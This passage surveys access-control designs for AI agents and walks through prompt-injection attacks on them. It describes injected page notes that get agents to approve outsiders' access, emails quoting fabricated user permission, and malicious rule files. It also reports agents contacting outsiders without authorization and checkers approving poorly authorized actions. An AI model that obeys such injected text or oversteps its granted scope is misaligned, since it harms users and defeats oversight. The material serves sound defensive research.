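Writing the rules once and reviewing them is better than having a model invent them for each task. In *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2025) had a model write policies for the same functions several times, using the setting that should make its answers most consistent. The policies' average similarity was 0.76 overall and only 0.60 in meaning, where 1 means identical. With their system, CSAgent, developers prepare rules in advance for each function and each likely purpose. For example, deleting a named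 file might require a check on its path, while a general cleanup might require a backup first. When a request arrives, a model only has to identify its purpose. This suits applications with predictable uses, but developers will miss some purposes, and the model can still pick the wrong one.

The deriver also needs some facts about the services, such as what their tools return and how they name things. It doesn't need to see every object. Under the rule `owner = alex`, for example, the enforcer can look up a file's owner when the agent tries to delete it. In the permission-checker study, commands to cancel a job often contained only an identifier. Even with explicit rules, the checkers missed 60% of the out-of-scope cancellations. Giving them the earlier tool results reduced this to 4%.

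The enforcer should then treat the rule as binding. Codex's checker rated authorization and risk separately. Even with explicit rules, it approved 16 of 30 medium-risk actions that it had rated as poorly authorized. Its explanations usually mentioned that the action was small or reversible. Those may be sensible grounds for deciding which actions deserve a warning, but approving actions on those grounds lets an agent exceed its scope whenever the harm looks modest.

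Some gaps will remain, so the deriver must be able to ask the user. A model's own confidence is a poor guide to when to ask, since GPT-OSS-120B marked many high-risk requests for immediate execution. Ordinary software could instead ask whenever an important field, such as the recipient or the amount, is empty. In at least 15 of Zhu and Wang's 40 unsafe drafts, the certificate contained no usable limits, so this check would have caught them.

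For the invoice request, a standing rule could define a supplier as any company in the user's accounts and allow Dana to receive totals but not attachments. The mail service can supply the date each message arrived. If the address book contains two Danas, the trusted component still has to ask the user which one they mean.

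## What does prompt injection do to each kind of request?

A deriver can set the wrong scope even when nobody is trying to mislead it. An attacker makes this harder, because text that steers the agent may also reach the component that limits it. In the invoice task, suppose one message in the user's mailbox contains hidden instructions from a stranger who wants her old mail. Those instructions could do damage in four ways:

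- The agent names wider permissions than the task needs.
- The agent declares a false but plausible purpose and gets access to match.
- The deriver reads the hostile text and sets the limits too wide.
- The agent misuses access it rightly holds.

*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its list of threats to multi-agent systems. Some injections lead an agent to acquire permissions its task doesn't require, and others get it to use its existing authority for the attacker's purposes. Access limits can prevent an agent from acquiring more authority, but they only contain the damage when it misuses what it already has.

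For any design, the outcome depends mostly on who wrote the input to the access decision, and when:

| Input to the decision | Who wrote it | When | Can an attacker influence it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request | The user | Before the agent opened any mail | No |
| Subject lines and file names | Often outsiders | Before the agent started | Yes, by writing them |
| The agent's list of permissions | The agent | After it read the mail | Yes |
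| The agent's statement of purpose | The agent | After it read the mail | Yes |
| Limits revised from tool results | A model | After it read the results | Yes |

If the deriver fixes a scope from the user's words before it reads any outside text, that text can't widen the scope. Any request the agent makes after reading outside text may come from the attacker, whether it names exact permissions or states an intent.

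### The agent names wider permissions

Suppose the mail service lets agents request mail by date, and the agent has permission to read this month's. After reading the hostile message, it requests last year's mail. The request is exact and correctly written, so the server will approve it if the organization's standing policy lets assistants read mail of any age. Step-up authorization doesn't help, because when the agent tries to open an old message, the server replies with the name of the permission the agent needs.

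A ceiling based on the user's request stops this attack because the request covers only this month's invoices. A capability system also stops it, because the agent has no reference to the old messages.

*The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) tested a closely related attack, in which the agent approves access for an outsider instead of requesting it for itself. In one scenario, a user asks a browser agent to read a page about a billing export and summarize the next steps. A two-sentence note on the page says that an access review has to be cleared first. The agent, signed in as the user, follows a link and approves an outside program's access to her account. In the other scenario, the user asks the agent to finish any setup tasks listed in a guide, and the agent registers an outsider's web address to receive the account's billing events.

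With Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5, the agent completed the unauthorized action in all 73 runs without a defense. When the page had a harmless note instead of an injection, the agent didn't attempt the action in any of 92 runs. Even after Hossen added an instruction that only the user's task could authorize a grant, Claude Haiku 4.5 approved the access in 7 of 10 runs.

Enforcing the same rule at the service worked much better. Before the agent started, the service received the program and account, or the web address, that the task named, and it refused everything else. The agent still sent the attacker's request in all 70 attack runs, but the service refused every one. The action succeeded in all 73 runs where the user's task named it.

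These were small tests, and newer models have overtaken the two Hossen used, so other agents may well resist more often. The service's refusals should carry over better to other agents, because the service only compares values. But the refusals depend on correct limits, which Hossen's software extracted by recognizing two fixed sentence patterns. Software that had to interpret ordinary requests would make mistakes.

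The attack also reached the user through the agent's final answer. In 49 of the 53 runs where the service blocked the approval of an outside program, that answer recommended approving the access review as a next step. A user who followed that advice would grant the access herself.

### Testing whether a permission is needed

Coding agents often load a file of project rules before they start work, and an attacker who can edit that file can use it to ask for extra access. All three attacks that succeeded against CapScope came through such a file. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen et al., 2026) presents a system that tests whether the task needs what the rules request. In the paper's example, the user asks an agent to rename a function, and the rules tell it to upload a project archive to an outside server first.

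1. A language model turns the rules into a list of permissions, *P*. Here they are to read the archive, run the transfer program and connect to the server.
2. The agent does the task in a sandbox with every permission in *P*, along with the basic access that the task needs.
3. For each permission *p*, the agent starts again from the original project without *p*. The rules still tell it to upload the archive.
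4. Software runs the same tests on the finished code from both runs.

If *A*(*P*) is the access the sandbox allows, *p* is unnecessary when both versions of the code pass the tests and

*A*(*P* ∖ {*p*}) ⊊ *A*(*P*).

The formula excludes removals that change nothing, such as taking away permission to read one file while the agent can still read the whole folder. Aletheia flags the rules if they contain even one unnecessary permission.

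Someone other than the author of the rules has to write the tests. Otherwise, an attacker could define the upload as part of finishing the job. Aletheia also ignores why the rules include a permission, so a good excuse doesn't help the attacker.

Aletheia flagged all 314 malicious rule files and 3 of 85 harmless ones. Checking a harmless file took 44 seconds and cost $0.22 on average. However, every run used the same renaming task and the same model, GPT-5.5. Renaming a function requires almost no unusual permissions, but a larger task might need network access, and a malicious rule could then use that access without being flagged. The experiment also doesn't measure how often agents would request these permissions themselves, because Aletheia extracted them from the rules before the agent started work.

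The method suits coding because a sandbox can restart the project each time. It would be much harder to use for payments unless the bank offered a realistic simulation.

### The agent declares a false but plausible purpose

If the agent has to state its purpose instead of listing permissions, it might respond to the hostile message by declaring that it needs last year's mail to check the invoices for duplicate charges. A bookkeeping assistant might sensibly do that, so a deriver that sees only the declaration has little reason to refuse. The agent may even be describing its plan accurately, if the message led it to treat the check as part of the user's task.

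Designs in which the agent declares its own task are therefore vulnerable, and signing the declaration doesn't help. Designs that start from the user's message resist prompt injection much better, because "add up this month's supplier invoices" doesn't give the agent access to last year's mail. PAuth, for example, compares each call with the text the user signed and doesn't use the agent's reasons. In a hybrid design, an agent that states a false purpose could still get anything below the ceiling, such as a message from the user's doctor that arrived this month.

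Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) show how well an appeal to context can work in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*. They gave an email assistant tasks that didn't authorize sending anything, such as summarizing the inbox. An attacking model then rewrote an incoming email, using feedback from each failure, until the assistant sent a reply or the attempts ran out. The rewritten emails succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the originals.

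The rewritten emails most often quoted a made-up earlier message in which the user gave permission. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model under attack, had recognized the same claim as an injection when the sender made it directly, but treated it as the user's instruction when it appeared as a quotation from her. The best of these emails also worked on other models without further changes, with success rates from 63.3% for GPT-5.4 to 92.6% for Gemini 3 Pro.

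Filters that look for suspicious wording are little use against this. The researchers wrote pairs of ordinary business emails that differed in one clause, and one email in each pair included a claim to authority the user hadn't given. Two widely used injection detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling them apart, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that better judgment by the agent can't fully solve prompt injection. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The approval may be real or made up by an attacker, but the agent sees the same email either way. If it pays with probability *p*, it carries out the attack with probability *p* and blocks a legitimate refund with probability 1 − *p*, so the two error rates always add up to 1.

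The proof doesn't show that such pairs always exist, and checking a trusted record of approvals would distinguish these two. The user's original request can serve the same purpose in an access decision if it arrives through a channel outsiders can't write to. An invented quotation in an email would then have no effect, because the deriver wouldn't take instructions from email.

This experiment measured whether agents acted on the false claims, not what they would have told a deriver. Still, an agent that sends an email because it thinks the user approved it would probably give the deriver that approval as its reason.

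Exact requests have a modest advantage against prompt injection because ordinary software can compare a list of permissions with a fixed limit. A person or model has to judge a statement of intent, which an attacker can try to make persuasive. The advantage disappears if a person or model also has to judge the list.

### The deriver reads hostile text

An attacker who can influence the deriver doesn't need to bypass the enforcer. If the deriver includes last year's mail in the scope, the enforcer will correctly allow the agent to read it.

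A deriver that reads only the user's request and trusted tool descriptions avoids this. But in the invoice task, it might also look at subject lines to identify the suppliers. The stranger could have written one of those days before the user typed her request, so deriving the scope before the agent starts isn't enough. Conseca withholds message bodies from its policy generator for this reason. A standing policy limits the damage if the deriver makes a mistake, and a person who reviews the scope might notice the mistake.

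Shi and colleagues' results with Progent suggest that isolation works well when the request describes the task clearly. They had GPT-4o write a policy from the user's task and the list of tools before the agent read any outside data. With this policy left unchanged, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 2.5% of the time, down from 39.9% with no defense.

On another benchmark, ASB, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. The deriver can't determine from the user's request which of two similar tools to trust, so an organization has to control which tools are on the list.

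Exact requests avoid this problem only in the narrow sense that they don't need a deriver to turn a stated intent into permissions. The agent chooses the permissions itself after reading the mail, so instructions injected into the mail can influence what it requests.

### When the task needs new access midway

Suppose one of the real invoices refers to a credit note from August, and the total will be wrong unless the agent reads that note. The hostile message also gives a reason to open older mail, so the agent makes similar requests for access after reading each message. The user's sentence mentions neither August nor last year, so the scope that protected her from the attack also blocks part of her task.

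*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) treats updating an agent's policy when the user makes a new request as an open research problem. In its example, a user asks a browser agent to comment on an issue in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, and then to summarize the issue. The system could erase the agent's context and derive a new policy, which is secure but discards what the agent has learned. If it keeps the context, it has to change the policy while the context contains untrusted text.

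This case is easier than the credit note because the user typed the second request herself. Argus, for example, adds each new instruction from the user to its record of what she authorized. The case becomes harder if she types "do the same for the other one", because the deriver may need the rest of the conversation to identify which one she means.

Progent lets a model revise the policy during the task. In one example, a user asks her agent to carry out the tasks in a particular email, and the first policy only allows the agent to find that email. The tasks are to summarize her recent messages and post the summary to her Slack account, so the agent needs more tools. One of those messages contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox, which would also require a new tool. After each call, a model that sees the task and the call, but not the result, decides whether the policy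 might need to change. A model reads the result and writes a new policy only if it might, and the new policy needs approval if it is wider than the old one.

On AgentDojo, approving every update automatically stopped slightly more attacks than leaving the first policy unchanged, but few of the updates widened the policy. Refusing every update that widened it did slightly better. No attack succeeded with human review, but the researchers assumed a careful reviewer who would reject an attacker's address. Attacks aimed at the model that updates the policy succeeded only slightly more often. But automatic approval did much worse in the *Trident* tests described earlier, where most tasks depend on the contents of an email or document.

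*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes Progent for relying on a model to filter malicious instructions out of tool results. That criticism is fair when policy updates take effect automatically. If someone has to approve each update that widens the policy, an attacker can't widen it silently, but the approver still has to distinguish the August credit note from the stranger's request.

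The guarantee also covers only how much the policy allows, not whether it allows the right thing. In the Slack example, the policy first permits messages to any Slack user, then narrows to the account name that a tool returns. If an attacker controlled that result, the policy could narrow to the attacker's account, and Progent would accept the change without asking. The agent would gain no new access, because it could already message that account, but the policy would now allow it to message only the attacker.

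Hossen's stricter design never takes limits from a page. The request to finish any setup tasks in a guide doesn't name a web address, so the service refuses every address, including legitimate ones. The user has to repeat the request with the address she wants. That is little trouble for a single address, but it would quickly become tiresome if she wanted her agent to work through a long list.

Sapien writes a new policy from material the user has told the agent to follow, such as her to-do list. Tiffany and colleagues argue that the user has made the list part of her request, and that an attacker who can edit it could add a malicious task without any injection. This argument is reasonable for a list only the user can edit, but much less so for an inbox anyone can write to.

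Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish useful changes of plan from harmful ones by where the new instruction came from and how much it changes the task. Applying both tests to the credit note, a system could let the agent open another message from the same supplier if Dana remained the only possible recipient, and ask the user before adding any other sender or recipient. A dishonest supplier could then make the agent read more of the supplier's own mail, but would gain little from it.

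### The agent misuses access it rightly holds

The agent can also do harm without requesting new access. It has to read the invoices and write to Dana, so malicious instructions hidden in an invoice could change what the agent tells her.

*METAPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attackers by their role in the task. A bystander, such as the sender of an unrelated newsletter, has no say in the invoice total. A participant, such as a supplier, legitimately decides what its own invoice says. *METAPI* therefore doesn't count an inflated bill as prompt injection, though it may well be fraud. The supplier's invoice would count if it changed the amount the agent reported for another supplier.

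They also distinguish attacks that add an action from attacks that redirect an action the task requires. Narrow scopes are good at stopping added actions because they can leave out anything the task doesn't require, such as forwarding old mail in the invoice task. Redirection is harder to stop because the agent uses the same permission for the right action and the wrong one. A scope or capability that names Dana prevents the agent from sending the total to someone else, but if it doesn't restrict the message text, the total can still be false. This is true whether the scope came from an exact request or an intent request.

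Most of the attacks that got past Sapien follow this pattern, because they worked through text the agent wrote. For example, one attacker tried to make a summary of interview feedback strongly recommend a rejected job candidate. On AgentDojo, 16.1% of the successful attacks exploited loose limits on reading, such as by having the agent open a web address the attacker chose. Even opening an address can leak private data, because the data can be written into the address.

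Sapien can use a second model to check whether a message faithfully reflects its source. An attacker may be able to fool that model too, but only into accepting a message that the other rules already allow.

Agents sometimes exceed their instructions in this way without an attacker. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave agents emails from a colleague that contained two requests. The user had authorized one, such as updating a tracker, but not the other, which was to write to someone outside the organization. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote to the outsider in 6% of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34%, and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the user said that outside messages needed her approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. An enforced scope with no outside recipients would have blocked all of these messages.

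Wang and colleagues converted three existing agent benchmarks into injection tests and used them to compare several defenses, including CaMeL, which takes the agent's plan from the user's request, and DRIFT, which uses a model to write its policies. None consistently combined strong security with a high rate of completed tasks. Surapani and colleagues argue that filtering hostile text and limiting authority each address only part of the problem.

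Dividing the invoice task would help. A separate model call could extract the amount from each invoice, and ordinary software could add up the amounts and put the total in a fixed message to Dana. A prompt injection in one invoice could then falsify only that invoice's amount, which the supplier could have done anyway by sending a false bill. This works for sums but not for a task such as summarizing a negotiation, where the agent has to combine everything it reads.

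### A comparison that still needs to be made

No published study seems to compare false declarations of intent with inflated permission requests on the same tasks. The closest is probably *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), which uses scripted attacks on the step where someone approves an agent's action. In one script, the agent describes the report email the user expects, but its actual call sends mail to the attacker. In another, the agent describes the action truthfully but presents it as routine and requested by the owner. The researchers scripted the agent's behavior, so these cases can't show which kind of request prompt injection distorts more often.

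A direct comparison would use a set of tasks whose minimal permissions are known and put one hostile message in the material the agent reads. The agent would attempt each task twice, once listing the permissions it wants and once stating its purpose, which a deriver would turn into permissions from the same catalog. In a third condition, used as a baseline, the deriver would use only the user's original request. The attacker should have the same number of attempts to improve the message in each condition, since a message that inflates a permission list may not produce a convincing purpose.

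The researchers would mainly measure how often the resulting grant covers the attacker's goal, whether or not the agent pursues it. They would also need runs with harmless messages, because a system that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Some tasks should need new access midway, and some should differ from the attacker's goal in only one detail, such as the account. In a test like this by Hossen, Claude Haiku 4.5 approved access to the wrong account in all five runs and GPT-5.5 in none of eight.

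The sample would have to be much larger than Hossen's. If the two kinds of request led to different outcomes on 30% of tasks, a study would need roughly 230 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-percentage-point difference in the attack rate at the usual 5% significance level.

The experiment should also vary whether the component that decides on access can see the user's original request. If false purposes succeed only when the request is hidden, designers could keep statements of purpose and show the user's words alongside them. If false purposes succeed even when the request is visible, designers shouldn't let an agent's explanation widen its access.

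## What can a person check when asked to approve?

Many of these systems leave hard cases to the user. PAuth prompts her to approve any call that doesn't match the task, and OAuth prompts her to approve new scopes. These prompts protect her only if she can tell a good request from a bad one, which depends on what the screen shows.

### Three screens for the invoice task

| What the screen shows | Errors a careful reader could catch | Errors she would miss |
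|---|---|---|
| A list of permissions: "View your email messages and settings" and "Send email on your behalf" | A permission the task has no use for, such as changing mail filters | Reading old mail, or writing to a stranger |
| A statement of purpose: "Add up this month's supplier invoices and send the total to Dana" | A misread task, such as adding up last month's invoices | Access that is wider than the purpose needs |
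| The purpose and the derived scope: the same sentence, then "Read mail received November 1–30 from billing@paper.example and accounts@freight.example. Send one message to dana@ledger.example" | The wrong Dana, the wrong dates or an unfamiliar supplier | A wrong total in the message |

From a list of permissions alone, a person can't tell whether the agent plans to copy the whole mailbox to a stranger. A stated purpose doesn't show whether the agent's token covers the whole mailbox, and a false one, such as checking last year's mail for duplicate charges, might even look diligent. When the request includes both purpose and scope, the person can compare them and notice, for example, that the agent is asking for last year's mail for a task about this month's invoices.

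Showing a person the scope works best when it is short. For the GitLab comment in Christodorescu and colleagues' example, the scope has three parts: open that issue, write in its comment box, and touch nothing else in GitLab or the browser session. Few people would read to the end of the scope for a task that needs thirty tools. A person also can't tell from the screen whether the system enforces the limits shown there.

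The studies below didn't compare these three screens directly, but they do show how people handle parts of them.

### Who reads a list of permissions

In 2011, Android showed users a list of permissions before they installed an app. *Android Permissions*, by Felt, Ha and colleagues, surveyed 308 users, and 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. The researchers also watched 24 people install a coupon app. Four looked at the permissions, ten knew about them but didn't look, and ten didn't know the page listed any. Three of those who knew said they used to look but had stopped.

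Few people understood the list of permissions. Each survey respondent answered three multiple-choice questions about what permissions allow, and only 8 of 302 got all three right. The scoring was strict, and about half of all answers included at least one correct choice, but some of the mistakes were large. The permission to place phone calls appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money", and 32% thought it let an app charge purchases to their credit card. Only 35% knew it let the app place calls.

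Still, a fifth of the lab participants could describe a time they had canceled an installation because of permissions. Felt and colleagues suggest that these people could protect others by writing reviews, which nearly all the lab participants read. That wouldn't work as well for agents, because a request made for one user's task has no reviews.

### Plain descriptions of single actions

Clearer wording doesn't solve the whole problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a scripted, simulated day. Sessions averaged about 11 minutes. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its assigned tasks. Each prompt described the action in plain English, including the data, recipient or amount.

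People who decided on every action approved 40% of those that went beyond the tasks. The rate ranged from 21% for posting publicly that the user was traveling to 88% for calling the airport to confirm a flight. Approval can be reasonable, since a user may welcome a phone call she didn't ask for. The 35% approval rate for letting the assistant read private messages that no task required is harder to explain.

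Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the out-of-task actions they were asked about. Overall, this group blocked 40% of out-of-task actions but felt no less in control than the group that decided on every action, which blocked 60%.

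Yan couldn't determine why they approved so much. Selection may explain some of the difference in approval rates, because people who chose "never" received no prompt to refuse. It doesn't explain why the group blocked fewer actions overall. The simulation also didn't put anyone's real money or messages at risk, so people may have been less careful than usual.

Software practitioners also vary in how closely they read permission requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 of them and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. These are self-reports, so the true share who read carefully is probably lower. A third said they had become less careful over time.

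Two thirds also said they were less likely to approve a request that didn't fit the task. This is a sensible test, and it is much easier to apply when the screen shows the task beside the request.

### Does a stated reason help?

iPhone apps can include a sentence explaining why they are requesting access. In 2014, Joshua Tan and colleagues surveyed 772 smartphone users and found that they were significantly more likely to approve requests that came with an explanation. That doesn't mean they made better decisions. An explanation helps people tell necessary requests from unnecessary ones only if it widens the gap between the shares of each that they approve. If both shares rise by ten points, people approve more requests but are no better at telling which are necessary.

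Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, provide some indirect evidence about *b*. They asked 205 people to train an imaginary personal assistant. Participants picked the data they thought a task needed, then decided which data the assistant could share. A quarter of the decisions included data that the task didn't need.

| Did the task need the data? | Did it seem necessary? | How often people shared it |
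|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 89% |
| Yes | No | 67% |
| No | Yes | 78% |
| No | No | 38% |

In a study by Wu and colleagues, people shared data that seemed necessary almost as often when the task didn't need it as when it did. A false but convincing reason could therefore do a lot of damage by making unnecessary data seem necessary. However, the study didn't randomly assign who saw reasons and who didn't. The data that seemed necessary may also have been less sensitive, which would make people more willing to share it. Every question also came with a warning that the assistant might collect data it didn't need, so people may share more in ordinary use without it.

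This evidence suggests that a stated reason makes people more likely to approve a request, but improves their decisions only when they can check it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) recommends that the system build explanations from facts it already holds, such as the task and the access requested, because an injected instruction may control the agent's explanation. If the invoice agent asks to read a credit note from August, the screen could show: "Your task covers November. After opening a message from freight.example, the agent asked to read August mail from the same sender." These facts give the user grounds both to approve the request and to be suspicious of it.

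Automatic reviewers seem to have a similar weakness. Anthropic found that its permission checker did worse on a set of unauthorized actions when it could read the agent's messages and the results of its tool calls. Anthropic now hides both from the checker, partly so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision.

### What a 93% approval rate means

Users of Anthropic's coding agent accept 93% of permission prompts, according to the company's March 2026 engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Researchers often cite this figure as evidence of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention because they see too many prompts. The post doesn't give the number of users or prompts, the period covered, or how long people spent reading.

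A 93% approval rate can't show how careful people were unless we also know how many requests deserved approval. If 93% of the requests were for reasonable actions, a perfectly careful user would approve only those, but a careless user could reach the same rate by refusing the wrong 7%.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides much better evidence. It gives a newer approval rate of 97% and describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts.

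Everyone should have refused the command, so the experiment measures how careful the testers were. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also published the results to support making automatic review the default, which gave it an interest in showing that manual review works badly. Still, these limits seem unlikely to explain a failure rate of 86%, and the decline over a session is what we would expect from approval fatigue. Email prompts may be easier to judge than shell commands, so the exact rate probably won't apply to the invoice agent.

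Fatigue also leads people to turn prompts off. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Users also can't always choose when to be asked. *How Agents Ask for Permission* describes tests of five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's chat mode offered no way to approve actions in advance, while Claude's chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though the user had chosen "Needs approval".

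### One approval for the whole task

PAuth addresses approval fatigue by having the user approve one description of the task instead of many separate calls. Some indirect evidence supports this approach. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of individual permission prompts, so they seem to engage more with plans. But users may reject a plan because they prefer another way of doing the work rather than because they noticed a security problem.

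The objection is that one careless approval then covers the whole task. The user also has to decide before the agent knows what the task involves, so the agent would still have to ask again about a need that appears later, such as the August credit note.

South and colleagues would use fixed rules for common cases and ask only about unusual or sensitive ones. Users would see fewer prompts, but they couldn't refuse a dangerous action that the system misclassified as routine. Yan suggests that the system could learn from repeated approvals and propose a narrow rule, such as always allowing messages to the same recipient. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference. A user who has clicked "yes" ten times without reading may well accept the proposed rule without reading it too.

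### A choice between grants

When several minimal grants would work, Xu recommends showing the alternatives to the approver. Suppose a mail service could filter messages by date or by sender, but not both. The invoice agent could then read either everything that arrived this month or everything the suppliers have ever sent. The first grant might expose a letter from the user's doctor, and the second might expose old contracts. The user probably knows which she would mind more, but no deriver can infer that from her request.

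However, most choices probably won't be this easy to understand. Few people could compare two cloud permissions that each cover hundreds of operations, and the Android results suggest that many would misunderstand even short labels. Offering two ways to say yes may also draw attention away from refusing. This proposal seems better suited to administrators, or to choices that the system can describe in terms of things the user recognizes.

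### Making larger increases harder to obtain

Parkinson and colleagues propose "elastic least privilege", in which extra access costs the agent more as it becomes more powerful or more dangerous. The agent starts with a small amount of free access. It can borrow more for a limited time, within bounds the owner sets, and pays from a budget that refills gradually. The cost per minute is

ρ = *s* Σ *h*ᵢ*w*ᵢ, with *s* = 1/(1 − φ),

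where the sum covers each piece of borrowed access. The weight *w* might be 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration, and *h* rises when the agent makes repeated requests. The last term, φ, measures how close the agent is to a forbidden combination. In their example, no session may combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change things. An agent with one of the three has φ = 1/3, so *s* = 1.5. With two, *s* = 3. The system refuses the third at any price.

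Suppose a coding agent has read public comments, which count as untrusted input, and must now repair a public project. The agent is charged 1.5 units per minute (1.5 × 1) to read the code. It is charged 12 units per minute (3 × 4) to both read and write, because writing to a public project adds a way to send data out. The agent can see these rates, so it has a reason to diagnose the problem first, request write access only when it is ready, and return the access early.

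The scheme also changes what the owner has to approve. In a simulated attack, an injected instruction makes the agent request access to another private code repository every minute. Each request takes more of the agent's budget, until too little is left for the ninth. The system then combines that request with the next 21 and asks the owner once whether to allow access to 22 private repositories, during a task meant only to summarize public comments. That is much easier to refuse than 22 separate prompts, each of which might look harmless.

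By then, however, the agent has already had access to eight private repositories, and only the ban on the forbidden combination stops it from publishing their contents. An attacker could also use up the budget to block the owner's real work. The prices are somewhat arbitrary, and Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers in the simulation to illustrate the idea. Nobody has yet shown that agents would respond to the prices, or that owners would make better decisions about the combined requests.

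The invoice task also has the forbidden combination, because outsiders wrote the invoices, the mailbox is private, and the message to Dana leaves the user's account. The system would therefore block the agent from sending the total unless the owner approved an exception, so the user would still have to check one message and one address.
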